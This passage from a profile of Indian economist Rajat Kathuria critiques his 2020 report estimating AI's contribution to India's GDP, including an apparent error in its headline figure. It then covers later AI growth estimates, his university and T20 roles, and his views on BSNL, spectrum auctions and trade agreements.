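Increasing intensity by 1.3 times its average of 0.029 adds 0.038 units. That is worth about $2.5 billion at the headline rate of $67.25 billion a unit, or about $25 million using the coefficient in the results table. If the phrase means that intensity rises to 1.3 times its old level, the gain using the table's coefficient is about $6 million. The published figure is almost 1.3 times $67.25 billion, so the researchers seem to have treated a rise of 1.3 times as a rise of 1.3 units.

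They warned that data on AI adoption were missing, that GDP statistics might not yet capture its benefits, and that its indirect effects were hard to measure. They also found no upward trend in AI intensity between 2008 and 2017. In an epilogue, they added that they had finished the analysis before Covid-19, which would probably speed up adoption, and that the estimates would need revisiting. These cautions are sensible, and most suggest that the true effect could be larger than the regression shows, but none explains a hundredfold difference between a coefficient and the dollar figure calculated from it.

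### Thirteen companies

The researchers also interviewed 13 Indian companies developing AI products. Most were young and had 11 to 50 employees. The interviews have the advantage of being about actual AI systems.

Nebulaa made a machine that judged the quality of grain from images. It cut the time per test from 30 minutes to almost nothing and the average cost from Rs 800 to Rs 200. Artelus had a system that could detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from images of the retina within three minutes, with a stated accuracy of 93 per cent.

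The grain test's result is easier to interpret because a buyer can compare the price and waiting time directly. A single accuracy figure for a medical test doesn't show how many sick patients it misses or how many healthy ones are sent for treatment. The researchers relied mainly on interviews with the developers, who had an incentive to choose their successes, and the report has no comparison group of businesses without the products.

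The companies were more informative about what held them back. Several could not find graduates with the right skills, and Aspiring Minds, which sold software for assessing job applicants, trained its own researchers. Firms working on public services often lacked data. Vassar Labs, which advised governments on water and farming, installed sensors to collect its own.

Most of the companies had seen no effect on jobs so far. But vPhrase, whose software wrote financial reports, said its customers saw a chance to automate the work of people who prepared presentations. The researchers concluded that the AI products of the time could replace only routine tasks that needed little thought.

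### Warnings and proposals

Kathuria and his co-authors were concerned about AI systems whose developers do not disclose the training data or design. People affected by such a system may be unable to tell whether its decisions are fair, and those decisions may reflect prejudices in the data. They also warned that AI can fail in situations unlike its training. Their example was a Google image classifier that recognised objects in ordinary poses but not in unusual ones, a weakness that could be dangerous in a self-driving car or a weapon. They expected owners of capital to gain relative to workers, and skilled workers relative to unskilled ones, unless new tasks and training kept pace with automation.

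Their proposals fall into five areas:

- **A lead agency.** One government body would coordinate work on AI, support socially useful products that the market might neglect, and review obstacles such as the ban on patenting algorithms.
- **Collaboration.** State and national governments would invite companies and universities into partnerships, and India would work with other countries, especially on hardware, where it lagged.
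- **Data sharing.** The government would join up public data held by separate departments and turn its open-data site, data.gov.in, into a national resource for AI, with personal details removed.
- **Skills.** Technology institutes would have to teach AI, with some social science included, and India would make it easier to recruit specialists from abroad.
- **Governance.** Ethics councils at publicly funded research centres would carry out algorithmic impact assessments, which examine how a system affects fairness and rights. People harmed by it could challenge the result and seek compensation, and where feasible agencies would publish the assessment for comment.

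The proposals on data and skills follow fairly directly from the interviews. The regression doesn't support them in particular, because it doesn't compare policies.

The impact assessments would have applied to some of the products the researchers praised. FaceTagr's facial recognition helped police in Tamil Nadu find missing children, and about 4,000 officers used it. The company said India had no standard for facial recognition. The report presents the system as a social benefit without discussing wrong matches or other ways the police might use it.

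India has since acted on similar ideas. NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025) describes the IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024 with a budget of more than Rs 10,000 crore over five years. The programme includes AI courses and a public platform with over 350 datasets. The government's task force and NITI Aayog had made related proposals before Kathuria did, so the similarity is not evidence that his report led to the programme.

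### How the headline spread

Kathuria invited guests to an online launch on 24 July 2020, and within days the national press had reported the 2.5 per cent figure. Business Standard included the definition of AI intensity, as did Business Today's *AI can add 2.5% to GDP with policy push, investment*. The Free Press Journal led with the proposals for a lead agency and a data strategy, but also gave the figure.

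Other accounts left out the unit. According to CRN India, Sanjay Gupta, the head of Google India, called the work a "seminal report" that estimated 2.5 per cent growth in GDP if India adopted AI "in a sustained way". In *Increase in AI by Indian firms can result in 2.5 per cent...* (2020), the India Brand Equity Foundation, a promotional body set up by the commerce ministry, attributed the gain to "a substantial rise" in AI. Both descriptions make the condition sound achievable, but it requires firms to spend more on software than they make in sales.

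On 26 August the Employees' Provident Fund Organisation, the government body that manages retirement savings for many Indian workers, sent the report to all its officers. Its covering circular listed the 0.05 per cent and the $67.25 billion consecutively as key findings. *Economic implications of AI* (2020), a blog post by the report's sponsor, NASSCOM, also gave both numbers without mentioning the gap between them. Two years later, NASSCOM's *AI Adoption Index* included the 0.05 per cent among its main figures, beside a separate claim that AI could add $500 billion to the economy by the 2026 financial year.

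### Later estimates

Newer estimates of AI's effect on India rely less on past software spending and more on assumptions about which work AI can do. In January 2026 Finger and Suphaphiphat reported simulations by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff in *Business Growth and Innovation Can Boost India's Productivity*. These suggest that AI could add 0.3 to 3 percentage points to TFP in Asia's emerging economies, including India, over ten years. Spread evenly, that is 0.03 to 0.3 points a year. The 2020 headline was a GDP gain near the top of the ten-year range "in the immediate term".

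The IMF simulations adjust the gain for each economy's exposure to AI, which depends on how much of its work AI could affect, and its preparedness, which depends on matters such as digital infrastructure and skills. *The Global Impact of AI*, a related IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), adds access to data and technology, and uses all three in a model of the world economy in which industries and countries affect one another. An article from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, reports results from a model of this kind, in which GDP in emerging markets is 3.0 to 3.5 per cent higher after ten years. Such models can include AI systems that did not exist when the 2020 data ended. Their weakness is that the results depend heavily on the productivity gain the modellers assume, which is one reason the IMF's range is so wide.

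NITI Aayog, working with the consultancy McKinsey, estimated a much larger gain. It found that using AI across industries could add $500 billion to $600 billion to GDP by 2035, or 8 to 9 per cent on top of a projected $6.6 trillion. The analysts divided about 850 occupations into 2,100 activities and estimated how much of this work AI and robots would take over by 2035. They then assumed that displaced workers would find other work in the same industry and be as productive as before, or up to 20 per cent less. If machines take over a tenth of an industry's work, for example, the industry in effect gains a tenth more workers. The gain would be smaller if displaced workers remained unemployed or moved to less productive jobs.

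In February 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said that AI could lift global growth by 0.8 per cent and that the effect on India would be about the same size, according to The Pioneer's *AI could lift global growth by 0.8%, says IMF Chief*. If she meant 0.8 percentage points every year, GDP would be about 8 per cent higher after a decade. That is well above the staff's range for TFP, although extra investment could account for some of the difference.

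In early 2026, actual growth figures could not yet show which of these estimates was more accurate. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said in April that macroeconomic data did not yet reflect the adoption of AI, as Lokmat Times reported in *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026). But nearly 60 per cent of Indian firms were already using some form of AI, according to Finger and Suphaphiphat.

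## Shiv Nadar University and public positions since 2021

Kathuria joined Shiv Nadar University on 1 April 2021 as a professor of economics and dean of its School of Humanities and Social Sciences, according to the Shiv Nadar Foundation's profile of him. The technology entrepreneur Shiv Nadar had founded the university, in Greater Noida near Delhi, ten years earlier. The previous dean, Ajay Dandekar, stayed on to chair the university's Center for Public Affairs and Critical Theory, according to The Tribune's *Shiv Nadar University appoints Dr. Rajat Kathuria as Dean*. ICRIER lists Kathuria as a senior visiting professor.

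He has since also become a pro-vice-chancellor, one of at least three deputies to the head of the university, and is responsible for humanities and social sciences. He probably took the post between March and July 2026. The university called him only dean in *TEFC 2026 debates India's path through a splintering trade system* (2026), its account of a March conference, but used the new title in *AI takes centre stage at Faculty Professional Development Programme* (2026), about staff training in July. At that training, he led the session on his school's academic priorities.

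The school has seven departments, from economics to the performing arts, and a programme in rural management. Students take shared core courses and electives from across the university, and undergraduates write a thesis in their final year. According to Shiv Nadar University's *Professor Rajat Kathuria*, Kathuria aims to unite the departments around sustainability, data and the local context. For example, several departments might study the same environmental problem, with students doing fieldwork near the campus. He also aims to hire researchers who fit the school's emphasis on the Global South.

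In 2025 the school accounted for 229 of the university's 909 graduates, second only to engineering, according to Shiv Nadar University's *Annual Report 2024-25*. The school awarded 3 of the 62 doctorates, compared with 31 in natural sciences and 20 in engineering. That is few for a school that emphasizes research so heavily, but doctorates take years, so one year's count is weak evidence of a dean's performance.

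New programmes have followed the themes he set out. In 2023 Shiv Nadar University started a master's degree on the problems of rural India, with fieldwork and internships. In November 2025 it launched a BA in Interdisciplinary Humanities and Social Sciences at an event in Hyderabad, which *Certificate Workshop on Using AI in the Classroom* (2025) describes. It is hard to tell from outside how much of this was Kathuria's own doing.

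### The T20 digital task force

During India's G20 presidency, from December 2022 to November 2023, Kathuria co-chaired the digital task force of Think20 (T20), according to his profile in *India's World*, a foreign affairs magazine. T20 is a network of think tanks that advises the G20, and it had seven task forces under India. The World Economic Forum's *The G20 Digital Agenda 2023* (2023) lists Anirban Sarma of the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, as the digital task force's chair.

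The task force worked on digital public infrastructure, meaning shared digital systems on which governments and companies can build services. India's best-known example is UPI, which moves money instantly between accounts at different banks. A new payment app can connect to UPI and reach customers of all those banks without building its own payment network.

Think20 India (2023) combined the work of all seven task forces in a communiqué of 31 July. Its digital chapter urged G20 governments to build such systems with private companies and to use common technical standards so that the systems can work together. It called for data protection to be designed in from the start and for the systems to be accountable to the public. It also proposed a new G20 working group to draft minimum principles, coordinate standards and assess the risks of building too fast. Other recommendations covered digital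 skills, open data and access for people kept offline by language, disability or poor schooling.

According to the communiqué, shared systems should encourage competition and prevent monopolies. UPI supports the first expectation more than the second. Many companies offer UPI apps, but two of them, PhonePe and Google Pay, handled about four-fifths of the payments in 2025. A shared network makes it easier for firms to enter a market, but most customers may still use only a few of them.

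Kathuria also co-wrote a T20 policy brief on digital trade and supply chains, dated 30 May 2023 on the T20 website. His five co-authors included Harsha Vardhana Singh, the former TRAI economic adviser with whom he had written about telecom reform more than twenty years earlier.

In his December 2024 interview with The Core, Kathuria said someone should estimate what India's digital payment and identity systems have added to GDP, as ICRIER once did for phones and the internet. He expects a very large effect because people no longer spend hours queuing to buy a railway ticket or pay a bill. The time saved is a real benefit, but much of it would not appear in GDP. It raises output only if people use it to produce something, or if shorter queues let the bank or railway serve customers at lower cost. A regression across states would also have the problem that richer places adopt new technology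 sooner.

### Should BSNL leave the retail market?

Kathuria would also like India's competing phone companies to share an underlying network. He argues that the state operators BSNL and MTNL should stop selling to the public and lease their networks to private firms. He thinks BSNL is good at nationwide infrastructure but poor at dealing with customers, and will struggle to compete with Airtel, Jio and Vodafone. He wants it to concentrate on BharatNet, a government project to bring optical fibre to village councils. The government conceived the project in 2011. Kathuria puts its target at 256,000 councils and estimates that it had reached 170,000 to 180,000 by 2024.

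The economic case for this is good. Because fibre is expensive to lay but cheap to share, several companies leasing one network may cost the country less than each building its own. A wholesaler with no retail customers also has no reason to obstruct retailers the way DoT did with its interconnection charges in the 1990s.

Kathuria's model is British Telecom, which he says developed networks and left the customers to private companies. This is only partly right, because BT never left retail and is still one of Britain's largest sellers of broadband. It did put its local network into a separate division, Openreach, in 2006, and rivals can lease lines from it on the same terms as BT's own retail business. BT's history therefore supports separating BSNL's network from its retail arm, a milder reform than closing the retail arm.

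Kathuria acknowledges BSNL's defence that it serves rural areas where private firms still don't go. If BSNL stopped selling there, a village could have fibre but no company offering a connection over it. The government could pay a private firm to take over the service, but only if a firm would accept a price the government could afford.

The other difficulty is jobs, because BSNL and MTNL employ many people and a wholesale business needs far fewer sales and service staff. Kathuria calls redeploying them a political obstacle but sets it aside to make the economic argument. He compares the phone companies to Air India, which the government privatised after years of covering its losses. The comparison helps explain the cost to taxpayers, but it doesn't show what would happen to the staff.

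BharatNet also fits his argument poorly, because BSNL did much of the building and the delays count against the idea that networks are its strength. BSNL's retail business has some value even to people who don't use it. When the private operators raised their prices in July 2024, BSNL gained millions of subscribers. Without BSNL, those customers would have had one fewer alternative, and the private operators would have had less reason to hold prices down.

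The government has kept BSNL in retail. It approved a rescue package of Rs 1.64 lakh crore (Rs 1.64 trillion) in 2022 and another of about Rs 89,000 crore in 2023, which included spectrum for 4G and 5G service. In September 2025 BSNL formally launched its own 4G network. The government has also given BSNL a leading part in the next stage of BharatNet, so the company is taking on the wholesale role Kathuria wants while staying in retail.

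### Auctions and their alternatives

Private mobile operators in India buy their spectrum at auction. In theory, the company that can use a frequency best will bid the most for it, and officials don't have to guess what it is worth. Kathuria told The Core that the government treats auctions as beyond discussion and should reconsider. He thinks another new operator, like Jio in 2016, is unlikely to appear, so the government could assign spectrum by administrative decision and avoid what he calls a costly process.

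The June 2024 auction partly supports his view. Operators bought only a small part of the spectrum on offer, mostly at the minimum price, and the government raised about Rs 11,300 crore. When there are few bidders, the price is largely the minimum that officials set, so it is weak evidence of what the spectrum is worth. He also says the government went from giving spectrum away almost free to using it to extract money from the industry. High payments can leave operators with less to invest in their networks.

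But existing operators may still want the same frequencies, and without an auction an official has to choose between them. India has tried letting officials choose. Kathuria recalls that a licence used to cost about Rs 1,650 crore and came with spectrum. As the market boomed, investors with no experience of telecoms applied to get the spectrum, and there were far more applications than the government could grant. It granted licences first come, first served, and he says there was "a lot of suspicion" about how it decided who had come first.

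The government issued 122 of these licences in 2008, at a price set in 2001. In February 2012 the Supreme Court cancelled all of them, ruling that the process had been arbitrary. The national auditor estimated that the government may have lost as much as Rs 1.76 lakh crore in revenue. Many people disputed this figure, which depends on what an auction would have raised. In 2017 a trial court acquitted the people accused of corruption in the case.

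Kathuria's proposal would avoid part of this, since a rush of speculators is less likely if only established operators can apply. But officials would still have to set the price and divide the best frequencies among three or four powerful companies. He doesn't explain what rule the officials would follow, though the case for his proposal depends on it.

He suggests learning from satellite broadband, for which the government plans to assign spectrum without an auction. Satellite is an imperfect test for mobile service because mobile operators generally need frequencies to themselves in each area. Satellite companies can often share frequencies with some coordination, so the government may not have to choose between them.

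Indian law already makes this distinction. The Telecommunications Act of 2023 made auctions the general rule and kept them for private mobile operators, but listed exceptions, including satellite services, BSNL and MTNL. In May 2025 TRAI recommended that satellite companies pay 4 per cent of their revenue for spectrum.

### Trade agreements

Kathuria has published little on AI since the 2020 report, and most of his recent writing is about trade. An exception is a 22 February 2023 column for the economics website Ideas for India, in which he judged the last full budget before the 2024 election "short on extravagance, long on substance".

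Kathuria's "Why openness to trade agreements is in India's interest" appeared in India's World on 6 March 2025, and he made a fuller case that year in an article for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. India is wary of trade agreements partly because it imports more from many of its partners than it sells to them. Kathuria replies that 70 to 80 per cent of India's imports under its agreements with East and South-East Asia (excluding Singapore) are intermediate goods, the parts and materials that Indian factories use. Cheaper components let Indian manufacturers sell their products for less, so this kind of deficit may help exports.

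He adds that exports to ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, rose from $5 billion in 2003 to more than $40 billion in 2022–23. But India's goods exports to the whole world grew about sevenfold in roughly the same period, so most of the rise might have happened without any agreement. His figures for finished goods, which show sales to ASEAN rising from $2 billion to over $20 billion, are slightly stronger evidence that an agreement helped.

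Kathuria wants India to join the CPTPP, a trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Mexico. He prefers it to RCEP, an Asian agreement that includes China. In a simulation he ran with a co-author, China supplied more than 75 per cent of the extra imports India would buy under RCEP. Imports would also rise under the CPTPP, but India would have more scope to increase its exports. Part of the CPTPP's attraction is that China is not a member, but China applied to join in 2021. If the members admit it, India could face much the same competition under both agreements.

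The CPTPP also has strict rules on labour, the environment and intellectual property, which Kathuria concedes can cancel out a poorer country's cost advantage. He suggests a "safety valve", under which each country would agree in advance how large a deficit or loss it could accept and what would happen if that limit were exceeded. This might reassure voters, but it is in tension with his argument that deficits are a poor measure of a trade agreement.

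He took up a similar problem in March 2026 at a conference he co-convened on trade, the environment and finance. He moderated a panel on whether carbon border charges, which make importers pay for the emissions from producing their goods, are climate policy or disguised protectionism. Shiv Nadar University reported the panellists' views but not his.

In an October 2025 interview for The Core, *The Give and Take Needed to Bring the India–US Trade Deal Back*, he recommended tariff cuts and selective concessions on trade with the United States. He also wanted India to diversify its trade and energy imports, and recognised that farming was politically sensitive.

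His boldest suggestion is that India offer to accept a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software, in return for something it wants, perhaps on agriculture. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have repeatedly renewed a temporary ban since 1998, and India has long resisted making it permanent. Kathuria argues that customs duties no longer bring in much revenue and that India, as a large exporter of digital services, gains from open digital markets. India and South Africa have argued at the WTO that developing countries will lose more revenue as downloads replace more physical goods. If they are right, the concession would cost India more each year, while any gain on agriculture might not grow.
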